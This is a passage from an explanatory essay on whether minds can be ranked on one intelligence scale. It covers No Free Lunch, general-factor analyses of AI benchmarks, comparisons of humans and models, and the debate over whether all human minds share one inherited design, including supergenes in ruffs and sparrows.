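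Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is close to Chollet's, though they object to calling such a system general. But a system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would be extremely general in the ordinary sense. They also leave "useful" undefined. A system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, so comparing two systems by learning speed requires somebody to weight the tasks, just as comparing them by performance does.

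### General and universal intelligence

LeCun had already claimed that humans are specialised before the paper appeared. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean performing well in all computable environments, which no human does. In their view, the brain is general in the weaker sense that, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable, as a Turing machine could.

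Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine, but say that even if it were, people could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because their time, memory and attention are finite.

The first half of this answer is persuasive. A cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so this kind of generality does not distinguish a person from a laptop. The second half sets too high a standard. Consider the rules that assign a yes or a no to every string of ten bits. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such strings and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits. No physical system, including an SAI, could learn more than a vanishingly small fraction of them, and nearly all of them are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. If generality meant covering a large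 share of all possible problems, nothing could have it, and the word would be useless for comparing a person with a chess program.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues give a mathematical reason for preferring specialists, the "No Free Lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for a good solution by trying one candidate after another. For any two such algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any number of tries m,

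Σ P(results | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(results | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible problems f

If every possible problem counts equally, all search algorithms perform equally well on average, as long as they never try the same candidate twice, so an algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that an AI able to do everything computable is not feasible.

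A small example shows why the result holds. A program sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third. Of the eight possible sequences, it is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111 if it always predicts that the second bit will repeat, and for the other four if it always predicts a change. Every other rule also gets four right, because each pair of opening bits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another.

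The tie depends on counting all eight sequences equally. In a world where each bit repeats the one before it 90% of the time, the first program is right 90% of the time and the second only 10%. When all sequences are equally likely, past bits contain no information about future ones, so no program can learn anything from them, even a specialized one. A program that predicts protein structures succeeds because proteins follow regular physical laws. If every mapping from amino-acid sequence to structure were equally likely, studying known proteins would not help it with new ones.

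The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs assumptions that fit its problems, but not that those assumptions must be narrow. Physics, languages and markets all contain persistent patterns and recurring causes, so a learner that expects them has an advantage in all three. A preference for simple explanations, which the Legg–Hutter score builds into its weights, is one such broad assumption. AIXI is the extreme case, since it loses to specialists in particular environments but has the highest weighted average score.

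Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on limited resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, and training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would beat a specialist at either task. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that training on many tasks can also help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and that a large model can route each query to a specialised part of itself. A superintelligence also only has to beat people, which a generalist could do even if it lost to the best protein-folding program.

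### Whether human abilities rise and fall together

A ladder could still be useful if a mind good at one thing was usually good at the rest, as is the case in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. Estimates of g from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g predicts job performance and educational attainment.

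"Variance" here means the differences between people's scores. If five tests had nothing in common, the largest factor would explain about 20% of the variance. If all five ranked people identically and by the same margins, it would explain 100%. A value of 40–60% on a large set of tests indicates a strong common pattern but leaves much of the variance unexplained.

Psychologists disagree about why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. One possibility is that g, the general factor, is a real property of the brain, such as processing speed. Another is that each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them. A third is that abilities help each other develop. In the last two cases, g summarises a person's performance without causing it.

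On any of these explanations, g describes differences among members of one species. Among cars, top speed may correlate with acceleration because better engines improve both, but that correlation is no basis for ranking a car against a boat. Likewise, a strong g among humans does not put humans and machines on one scale.

### Whether AI abilities do

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI models instead of people, using benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) instead of mental tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although only 19 had complete results on his main set of five benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed a larger sample in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The research institute Epoch AI analysed the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.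 An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) is useful for comparison.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about 50% |
| Krakauer, main set | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |
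| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives a similar figure of almost 70% for another dataset, but finds up to three factors that are larger than chance would produce. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies use different methods and tests, but all of the studies find one large factor, usually larger than the one found in humans.

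AI benchmark scores share a large common factor partly because AI models differ from one another much more than adult humans do. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as ten-year-olds are better than five-year-olds at nearly everything, and a sample that mixes ages will show a large common factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of this effect. When Krakauer removes the average improvement over time, the first factor's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%. That is still high, so release dates explain only part of the pattern.

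The abilities may also be becoming less correlated. Krakauer's figure falls to 64% for models released from September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. But this rests on four models, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor. He also finds that once the common factor is removed, most correlations between the tests turn negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. Most of this is probably an effect of the arithmetic, because when five tests count almost equally towards a common factor, a model's remaining scores have to add up to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stay positive are more informative. They link advanced mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

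Other studies also find structure beneath the common factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor but finds that results on tests with similar content, such as two sets of mathematics questions, are related beyond what that factor explains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues with three factors, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so the factors are related but distinct. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, who analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography* (2026), warn that leaderboard rankings also contain substantial measurement noise.

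Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. A second, borderline-significant factor mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, which Epoch AI considers slight evidence for the contingent world. Those models were good at long tasks on a computer, which Anthropic had concentrated on, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. If the world is contingent, AI can keep improving in all these abilities only as long as somebody pays for each improvement.

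### People and machines on the same tests

None of these factor analyses includes people. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds them to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. The Policy Lab fitted nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the models and found that one scale could not describe them all. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. To build a single scale, the Policy Lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that humans find easy.

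It therefore used four scales, which predicted held-out scores much better than one. In late August 2026 the results were:

| Scale | Best models compared with humans |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer) | about level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | probably above average people, below experts |
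| Older question-answering tests | unclear, because nobody has run them on recent models |

AI models have a large lead over people in science. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, the best model scored 81% and experts scored 43%. The Policy Lab cautions that such tests reward broad recall more than research ability. Whether models lead on abstract puzzles is less certain, because the best models came out below the average person in four of the analysis's ten runs. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the analysis depends heavily on assumptions about which groups and models should be better than others.

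A single model's abilities can be just as uneven. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models simple tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5 solved 60.5% of a set of pattern puzzles written in symbols, compared with 44.4% for a small group of humans. In another test, the player searches a grid of boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already ruled out. When earlier moves were visible to both, people scored about 0.98 out of 1, while GPT-5 scored 0.631 if it was given the grid only as an image. GPT-5's score rose to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description of the same grid, although the text contained no new information.

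People had trouble remembering their moves, whereas the models already had a record and had trouble using it. This fits the idea of strange intelligence. For eight of the ten models, the conditions that were hard for people were largely unrelated to those that were hard for the model, or were the reverse. But the pattern of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well as two people's patterns match each other. The human sample had only eleven people, but the result suggests that more capable models may not always be stranger.

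Uneven abilities are compatible with the view that intelligence forms a continuum. Genewein and colleagues, who defend that view, expect a system's abilities to be uneven relative to human level even if its Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly. But any single score hides such gaps, as GPT-5's total did on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Ranking minds without a scale

Some minds can be compared without a common scale. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. The scores below are for three invented minds.

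| Mind | Translation | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Long projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| C | 99 | 95 | 30 | 70 | 73.5 |

B ties with A on visual puzzles and beats it on everything else, so no choice of weights can put A ahead. The order of B and C depends on the weights, because C is better at translation and mathematics, while B is better at visual puzzles and long projects. B is slightly ahead on a plain average, but C leads by 78.6 to 76 if translation counts double.

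Dominance is also unaffected by the scale used to score each task, since it depends only on which mind does better at each one, not by how much. This matters because equal steps on a test need not be equal steps in ability, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100, for example, may not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130.

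The Policy Lab used the same idea to order its human groups. It assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every scale, and that a committee is at least as good as any one of its members. It did not rank a top individual performer against a committee of experts, because neither is obviously better at everything. By this standard, the best models of August 2026 cannot be ranked above or below human experts, because they lead in scientific knowledge and trail on abstract puzzles.

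A single exception is enough to rule out dominance. If each task were an independent coin flip between two minds, the chance that one or the other would win all four tasks would be 1 in 8, and with twenty tasks it would be about 1 in 500,000. Dominance is common only when abilities rise together, so the evidence for a common factor matters even to someone who rejects the ladder.

Superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense means being better than people at every task, so it doesn't require measuring intelligence on a single scale. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" allows exceptions, so someone has to decide how much they matter. But if a system beats people at 990 tasks out of 1,000, people would rank higher only if the weights were concentrated on the other ten.

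Chilson and Schwitzgebel think an AI that outperforms people in every area is much less likely than one with a mixture of superhuman strengths and weaknesses. They expect people to keep the lead in some areas as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. But a different architecture is only a reason to expect a different pattern of abilities. An AI's abilities could be very uneven and even the weakest could still exceed the human level.

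The lack of a single scale is a bigger problem for arguments about how fast intelligence would grow. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) objects that Bostrom switches between meanings of intelligence. He means the whole range of human cognitive abilities when he argues that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI, but he treats intelligence as one quantity that feeds its own growth when he argues that it would then grow exponentially. If designing AI takes many separate abilities, improving one may do little for the others. A commenter replied that a system could improve several abilities at once. This is true, so the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, but anyone making it still has to show that the abilities needed to design better AI can all be improved together, and that none lags far enough behind to slow the rest.

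## The argument that all human minds share one design

Comparing people by the general factor g works best if everyone has the same kind of mind and only its settings differ. This is far from obvious, because no two people except identical twins have the same genes, and people differ greatly in temperament, talent and what they report going on in their heads. Tooby and Cosmides helped to found evolutionary psychology, which explains mental abilities as products of natural selection. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), they argue that sexual reproduction nevertheless forces all humans to share one complex mental design. If they are right, people can learn about only one design of mind from one another.

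### The argument step by step

1. A complex adaptation is an evolved mechanism with many interdependent parts, such as an eye. Building one takes many genes, often hundreds or thousands. Mental mechanisms such as vision and language are complex in this sense.
2. The parts have to fit together. A large change to one part stops the whole mechanism unless other parts change to match.
3. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, because each parent passes on a random half of his or her genes.
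4. Machinery built from genes that only some people carry would therefore rarely assemble, and anyone who had it would rarely pass it on whole.
5. So nearly everybody must carry the genes for any complex mental machinery that exists.
6. Inherited differences between people are therefore mostly matters of degree, such as how easily a shared mechanism switches on.

Tooby and Cosmides support the first step with the history of AI, where programmers found that even moving a few blocks around a small area takes elaborate procedures. They support the fourth with the female reproductive system, which depends on thousands of genes acting together. Men also carry the genes for building a uterus and pass them on to their daughters. If only women carried those genes, and only men carried the genes for male organs, their children would inherit random mixtures and could not reproduce.

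No two stomachs have exactly the same size, shape or acidity, but almost everyone's stomach has the same basic plan and connections. Tooby and Cosmides see no reason why the mind should have evolved differently from the body. They expect lacking a major "mental organ" to be about as rare as lacking a pancreas.

A highly heritable trait is therefore usually not a complex adaptation. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people comes from differences in their genes. The number of legs people are born with has a heritability of about zero, because virtually everyone has the genes for two. Suppose everyone also has the same mechanism for learning to fear snakes, but some people inherit a lower threshold for triggering it. After the same experiences, one person may develop a phobia while another does not, and it can look as though only the first has the mechanism.

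### Four kinds of variation

How much variation a machine can tolerate depends on what varies. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish four kinds.

| Kind of variation | Effect | In a car | In people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial | none on how the machine works | the colour of a hose | proteins that differ but do the same job |
| Limited functional | works somewhat better or worse | a slightly better pump | an easily triggered temper |
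| Disruptive | the machine fails | a part that does not fit | phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder that can damage the brain |
| Radical but coordinated | a different working design | another model | male and female bodies |

Natural selection works almost entirely with limited functional variation, because chance mutations hardly ever change many parts at once in a way that works together, whereas engineers make coordinated changes whenever they bring out a new model. The argument therefore limits how much members of a sexually reproducing species can differ, but not how much designed minds can.

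### Why so much genetic diversity remains

Selection tends to reduce genetic variation, because the better variant of a gene spreads until everyone has it, so it is puzzling that humans still carry so many variants. It is also puzzling that most complex animals reproduce sexually, when cloning would keep a working design intact.

Tooby and Cosmides explain both puzzles by parasites, including the microorganisms that cause disease. A parasite species may go through nearly a million generations during one host's life, so it can adapt to that host's proteins much faster than the host's descendants can evolve new defences. If the host reproduced by cloning, the same parasites would be just as well adapted to all its offspring. Sexual reproduction instead gives each offspring a new combination of proteins. Rare proteins give the most protection, because parasites adapt to the common ones, and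 this advantage keeps many variants in the population.

Human bodies can share a layout and work in the same way while their proteins differ enough to stop parasites from spreading between them. Similarly, three houses can have the same layout even if one is built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot move next door and eat the brick one.

Some of this protein diversity incidentally affects the brain. Tooby and Cosmides compare the result to giving identical people 10,000 randomly scattered microscopic lesions each, plus a few larger ones. They would all end up with slightly different memories, reflexes, tastes and talents, but nobody would gain a new faculty.

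The theory also fits how human genetic variation is distributed. People catch diseases mainly from their neighbours, so being genetically different from them is an advantage. About 85% of the variation lies within a single tribe or nation, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7% between "races". But the argument for a shared design does not depend on parasites. Reshuffling would break up machinery that relied on many uncommon genes, whatever keeps genetic diversity in the population.

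### The arithmetic of assembly

Yudkowsky made the argument popular among people who write about AI. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each at a frequency of 10% in the population. If the genes occur independently, the chance of getting all six is

0.1⁶ = 0.000001, or one in a million.

This is the right figure for a single sperm or egg, which holds one copy of each gene. A person has two copies, one from each parent. If a copy from either parent is enough, the chance of having a given gene is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the chance of having all six is

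0.19⁶ ≈ 0.000047, or about one in 21,000.

A city of a million people would then have about 47 people with the complete adaptation instead of one. If the adaptation needed two copies of each gene, the chance would fall to one in a trillion.

The refinement makes such people much less rare, but it does not help them pass the adaptation on. Suppose someone with one copy of each of the six genes has children with a randomly chosen partner. Each child has a 55% chance of getting a given gene from at least one parent, so the chance of getting all six is 0.55⁶, or about one in 36. Because the adaptation is nearly always lost in the next generation, natural selection can do little to spread it.

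Six is also a very small number of genes for a complex adaptation. With 100 genes at a frequency of 50% each, about one person in three trillion would have the full set, even if one copy of each gene were enough. For the adaptation to work in 99% of people, each gene would need a frequency of about 99%. So the conclusion that the genes must be nearly universal still holds when one copy is enough, as long as the genes occur independently.

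Yudkowsky infers that X-Men, comic-book mutants with elaborate powers that other people lack, cannot exist. He also infers that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a "village idiot", although we cannot tell from a shared design how far apart their abilities were. Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common gene variants that happened to work well together, and each of his children would have inherited only about half of them.

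### Human universals

Yudkowsky cites as evidence the anthropologist Donald E. Brown's list of human universals, features found in every known culture. People everywhere tell stories, make promises, keep secrets, hold marriage rituals and have a sense of humour. Yudkowsky adds that people everywhere feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise and show them with the same facial expressions. He considers the expressions especially strong evidence, because no obvious selection pressure requires a smile to look the way it does.

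Some of this is less certain than he suggests. Psychologists disagree about how uniform facial expressions are and how similarly people from different societies interpret them. Some universals could also have causes other than a shared inherited design. Every society has to raise children and settle disputes, so any flexible learner might start making promises without an inherited mechanism for it.

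Knowing that a mechanism is universal can also be of little use in predicting how a particular person will react. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that even if everybody has a mechanism for pity, the amount people feel ranges from a great deal to none at all. This is a valid objection to using the argument to predict individuals, but the argument itself is compatible with large differences of degree.

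### Whether a gene has to wait for its partner

Yudkowsky says that if gene B depends on gene A, then A must become nearly universal before there is much selection in favour of B. Another reader pointed out that this is too strong. Suppose B gives its carriers 5% more surviving children when they also have A, and does nothing otherwise. If 20% of people have A, then B's average advantage is 1%. While B is rare, it still spreads, doubling in frequency about every 70 generations, compared with every 14 if everyone had A.

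The objection works for two genes but becomes much weaker as the number grows. In the six-gene case, a gene that is useful only with the other five would benefit only about one person in 4,000, because the rest would lack at least one of the five. Its 5% advantage would shrink to about 0.001%, and its frequency would take some 56,000 generations to double, which is more than a million years in humans. Chance would probably overwhelm such weak selection. Complex machinery still has to evolve mostly by adding one useful gene at a time to others already common.

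If something holds gene A at 20% permanently, gene B could still spread to everyone, but only people with A would show B's effect. A would then act as a switch for machinery whose other parts everyone has.

### Switches and balanced types

Tooby and Cosmides accept that one species can contain several complex designs, such as the two sexes. They claim that these designs do not come from different large sets of genes. Both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and in mammals a gene on the Y chromosome determines which design develops. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines sex instead.

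The argument that all human minds share one design is much stronger if "design" means the instructions that everybody carries than if it means the machinery that develops from them. A single gene that acts as a switch changes very little in those instructions, but it could give two people substantially different minds.

Selection can keep two types in a population by favouring whichever is rarer. For example, birds that look for brown moths overlook green ones until green moths become common and the birds start looking for those instead. Biologists call the result a balanced polymorphism. Personality types could persist in the same way if bold people did best when most others were cautious, and vice versa.

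Tooby and Cosmides set three conditions for accepting such a case in humans. The traits of each type must form a coherent strategy, they must show signs of having evolved for that purpose, and each strategy must become less successful as it becomes more common. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met all three. They also expected people to choose strategies mainly by responding to their surroundings. A person genetically fixed as aggressive from conception would be at a disadvantage in a peaceful society, whereas a person who learns from experience can adjust. They considered genetic switches for personality unlikely but did not rule them out.

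### Buller's objections to the genetic argument

The philosopher David Buller thinks they should have conceded more. In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, he draws on the biologist David Sloan Wilson for three objections to the argument from sexual reproduction.

Buller's first counterexample is a small marine crustacean, *P. sculpta*, whose males come in three sizes. Large males guard harems of females inside sponges. Small males sneak past them, and medium males get in by imitating female courtship. The three types differ genetically and have equal reproductive success. Buller concludes that the argument must be mistaken, because it would rule out such species. The argument certainly cannot show that every sexual species has one type of male. But if one gene or a few genes determine which type a male becomes, the crustacean fits Tooby and Cosmides's account of switches.

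Buller also objects that selection can preserve differences of degree. The difference between the sexes began this way, when selection favoured large reproductive cells, which could store nutrients, and small ones, which could move quickly, over those in between. So a difference of degree may eventually become one of kind. Tooby and Cosmides allow that selection can maintain some differences of degree, but they usually assume that heritable differences are neutral or harmful, and Buller is right that this has to be checked trait by trait.

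Buller's last objection is that two designs can differ greatly without differing in many genes. A single gene, SRY, starts male development in a body whose other genes are shared by both sexes, and other single-gene differences could have large effects on the mind. Of his three objections, this one most weakens the claim that developed minds are all alike. It weakens the genetic argument less, because Tooby and Cosmides use the same example and Buller does not identify a human psychological switch other than sex.

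Yudkowsky calls the sexes the "single allowed exception" to this shared design, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction. But any two types that selection keeps in balance could persist for the same reason, so sex is the clearest known exception in humans and need not be the only one. Even between the sexes, differences should develop only where selection favours different things in each. Men have nipples, for example, because women need them and they do men no harm.

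### Supergenes in two birds

Tooby and Cosmides held that sets of genes differing between individuals could not produce coordinated types even in principle, because reproduction would break the sets up. This claim is stronger than saying that such types usually depend on switches, and supergenes show that it is wrong. A supergene is a block of DNA containing many genes that animals inherit as a unit.

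Most supergenes begin with an inversion, in which a stretch of chromosome breaks off and is reinserted backwards. Parents normally swap pieces between the two copies of a chromosome when they make sperm or eggs. If only one copy has the inversion, a single swap inside the inverted stretch produces sperm or eggs with missing or extra DNA. The blocks that are passed on to offspring are therefore intact, so the genes inside them stay together and can evolve together.

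The ruff, a wading bird, has three types of male. Loveland, Giraldo-Deck and Kelly (2022), in *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry*, trace the types to a block of about 125 genes:

- Independents have the ordinary version of the block. They have dark feathers, defend small territories and court females.
- Satellites are mostly white and do not fight. They join Independents in courtship displays.
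- Faeders are small and look like females. They neither fight nor display, and they mate by stealth.

*Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs* reports that Satellites make up about 10–20% of wild ruffs and Faeders about 1–2%. The Faeder version has survived reshuffling for 3.8 million years, probably because it has opposite effects in the two sexes. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* reports that captive Faeder females produce fewer surviving young than ordinary females, and infers that Faeder males most likely make up for this by doing better than average.

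The white-throated sparrow has an even larger block, with over 1,000 genes. *Dynamic molecular evolution of a supergene with suppressed recombination in white-throated sparrows* (Jeong, Baran and colleagues, 2022) describes two types that occur in both sexes. White-striped birds have one copy of the rearranged block, are more aggressive and mate more often outside the pair. Tan-striped birds have no copy and put more effort into raising their young. Over 99% of breeding pairs contain one bird of each type, which keeps both types common.

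When genes are locked together, selection cannot easily remove a harmful mutation without losing the useful genes around it. A ruff with two copies of the inverted block dies. In the sparrow, Jeong and colleagues find about a tenth as much genetic diversity in the rearranged block as in the ordinary one, along with weak signs of decay. These drawbacks may help explain why supergenes are not more common.

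It is less clear that either bird has two kinds of mind. All the types share most of their behaviour, and much of the difference is in how much they fight, court or care for young. In the ruff, one enzyme may cause a large part of that difference. *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* (Loveland, Zemella and colleagues, 2025) links the low testosterone of Satellites and Faeders to HSD17B2, a gene inside the block. Vladimir Jovanović, a member of the team, told Freie Universität Berlin (2025) that the result shows how far-reaching a single gene's effects on complex behaviour can be.

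In an earlier experiment that points the same way, researchers gave female ruffs testosterone, and the females grew male plumage and behaved like males of their own genetic type. They already carried the machinery for male courtship and needed only a hormone to activate it, much as Tooby and Cosmides would predict. But hormones are probably only part of the explanation, since Loveland and colleagues expect the block to also affect how the brain develops. At least two genes inside the sparrow's block affect aggression. Supergenes therefore refute the claim of impossibility, but the types they produce still look like large adjustments to shared machinery.

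### Whether humans have supergenes

The human sexes may also depend on genes that inversions have locked together. According to *Sexes Are Polymorphisms*, the mammalian Y chromosome began as an ordinary chromosome on which the gene SRY evolved some 160 to 200 million years ago, and a series of inversions then locked other genes to SRY. On this account, the exception that Yudkowsky allows has much the same genetic basis as the types of ruff.

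Tooby and Cosmides wrote in 1990 that nobody had found a human supergene linking 100 functional genes. In *Genomic architecture and functional effects of potential human inversion supergenes*, Campoy, Puig and colleagues (2022) still describe human supergenes as practically unknown. Their best candidate is an inversion on chromosome 17 (at 17q21.31). It has two versions that do not mix, and Campoy and colleagues link the difference between them to 64 traits, including neuroticism, cognitive ability, risk-taking, lung function and the makeup of the blood.

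The effects on the brain are too small to suggest two types of people. Wang, Makowski and colleagues (2023), in *Chromosomal inversion polymorphisms shape human brain morphology*, studied brain scans and common inversions in 33,018 adults of European ancestry. The chromosome 17 inversion had the largest effect on the brain's surface, but it explained only 0.86% of the variance in area even in the region it affected most.

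The inversion's distribution is also hard to reconcile with a separate mental design. The inverted version reaches frequencies of 20–37% around the Mediterranean but is virtually absent in East Asia. If it contained the genes for a mental faculty, whole populations would lack that faculty, and no one has observed such a lack. The inversion therefore belongs among the differences of degree. The scans measured the size and shape of brain regions, so they could have missed a difference in how those regions are connected, but there is no evidence of one.

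### How much of the machinery genes build

Buller also doubts the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that genes specify the mind's machinery. Evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides hold that the mind contains hundreds or thousands of specialised mechanisms, each shaped by an ancient problem such as choosing a mate or avoiding predators. Buller thinks that genes mostly build a flexible brain with a few learning biases, and that experience shapes the rest of the mind.

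Face recognition is one of his examples. Infants look longer at anything with three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and at first show no preference for real faces. Specialised brain structures for faces develop gradually as the child sees more faces. The brain starts with a surplus of connections and loses those it rarely uses, so the adult structure depends heavily on what the child experienced.

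The best-known evidence for a specialised mechanism comes from a puzzle in which people say which of four cards they would turn over to check a rule. About 4% choose correctly when the rule is "if a card has an R on one side, it has a 2 on the other", but 73% do when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Cosmides attributed such results to an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. Buller replies that the two rules also differ in logic, because the second imposes a duty, which draws attention at once to the people who might be breaking it. He adds that people do about as well on rules that impose no duty if those rules concern realistic situations. A general ability to reason could therefore explain the results.

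Buller goes too far when he concludes that natural selection has not shaped the specialised structures in an adult brain. Selection can favour genes that reliably produce a certain structure in the environment where children normally grow up, and Tooby and Cosmides say explicitly that evolution acts on this relationship between genes and environment. But Buller is right that a structure found in every adult need not have its own set of genes.

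If Buller is right about flexibility, the argument from sexual reproduction still applies to the learning process, which is complex and must depend on many genes. All healthy newborns would share that process, but the machinery they end up with could differ more, depending on what they learn. The argument therefore gives more support to a shared starting point than to a shared adult mind.

Tooby and Cosmides also compare the mind with human anatomy, where one textbook describes people all over the world. Buller replies that uniformity in whole organs is little evidence of uniformity in finer structures. He adds that two eyes and two hands are much older than humanity, so they provide no evidence about mechanisms that evolved recently. This limits the comparison, although much of the mind, including vision, fear and learning, is also older than humanity.

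Buller also denies that humans still have the minds of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. About 400 generations have passed since farming began, and guppies that researchers moved away from predators evolved later maturity and larger offspring in 18. In *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), written partly against Yudkowsky's view, Kaj Sotala stresses that small adaptations can spread quickly and have large effects even when there has been no time for complex new ones. Adult tolerance of milk, which spread among peoples who kept cattle, is the standard example. Such changes could make populations or individuals differ noticeably in temperament, but they would do so by adjusting machinery that everyone has.

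### Inner differences

Some people report inner lives so different from other people's that a shared design can seem hard to believe. These reports can reflect a difference of degree, a missing part or different machinery. Only different machinery would be a serious problem for the argument.

| Difference | Best classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quick temper, fear of snakes | degree | a shared mechanism with a different threshold |
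| Red–green colour blindness | missing part | a light-sensitive pigment is absent or altered |
| Face blindness | degree in many cases, missing part in some | ability varies widely, but brain injury can remove it |
| Aphantasia | degree or missing part | images range from vivid to none |
| Strength of visual illusions across cultures | degree | experience probably tunes a shared visual system |
| Reading | different machinery, acquired by learning | almost any child can develop it with teaching |

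Aphantasia is the inability to picture things voluntarily. When asked to imagine an apple, most people have an experience something like seeing one, while people with aphantasia know what an apple looks like but see nothing. Reports of imagery range from almost lifelike to dim to absent, which suggests a difference of degree. Many people with aphantasia still have visual dreams, so at least some of them seem able to form mental images, but not at will. They can still recognise objects and answer many questions about how things look, perhaps by using another strategy. If so, two people may solve the same problem in different ways without either having inherited a faculty that the other lacks.

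People with face blindness can see a face clearly and still fail to recognise it, even when it is a friend's. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said, without naming a source, that perhaps 2% of the population has the condition, and suspected that there are several steps between face blindness and ordinary ability. Buller's account of development could explain these steps, because a slightly weaker bias towards faces in infancy could leave a child with much less practice. Some people lose the ability suddenly after a brain injury, which looks more like a missing part, but neither form gives the person any new mental machinery.

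Differences between cultures are harder to classify. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends make two equal lines look unequal, and the effect is much weaker in some societies than in others. Even basic perception therefore varies, but a shared visual system that adjusts to its surroundings would also produce this variation. Tooby and Cosmides explain some differences in social behaviour similarly. A child who grows up amid constant violence may become quicker to fight because the same mechanism has received different information.

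Reading is the best example of adults having different mental mechanisms. Literate adults have brain circuits specialised for written words, and adults who never learned to read do not. Writing is too recent for evolution to have built those circuits, so they must come from the flexibility that Buller describes. These circuits are evidence against all adult minds containing the same mechanisms, but not against a shared inherited design, because almost any child can acquire them.

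None of these differences is a complex inherited faculty that some people have and others could never develop. But researchers have searched for such a faculty much less thoroughly than they have studied bodies. An extra organ would show up in an operation or a scan, whereas people with aphantasia often reach adulthood before discovering that others mean it literally when they talk about seeing something in the mind's eye. Face-blind people may learn to recognise friends by voice, hair or walk and never mention the problem. Other inner differences could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

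## How wide the range of human ability is

If all humans share one inherited mental design, Einstein and the dullest person he ever met had nearly the same kind of brain. Their abilities could still have been far apart, just as two cars of the same model perform very differently when one has a worn engine. The human range is the distance between weak and best human performance on a task. It affects how much warning people would get before AI surpasses the best humans. A machine might pass them soon after it catches up with the weakest if the range is narrow, but if it is wide, people should see machines at many levels in between.

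### Einstein on a longer scale

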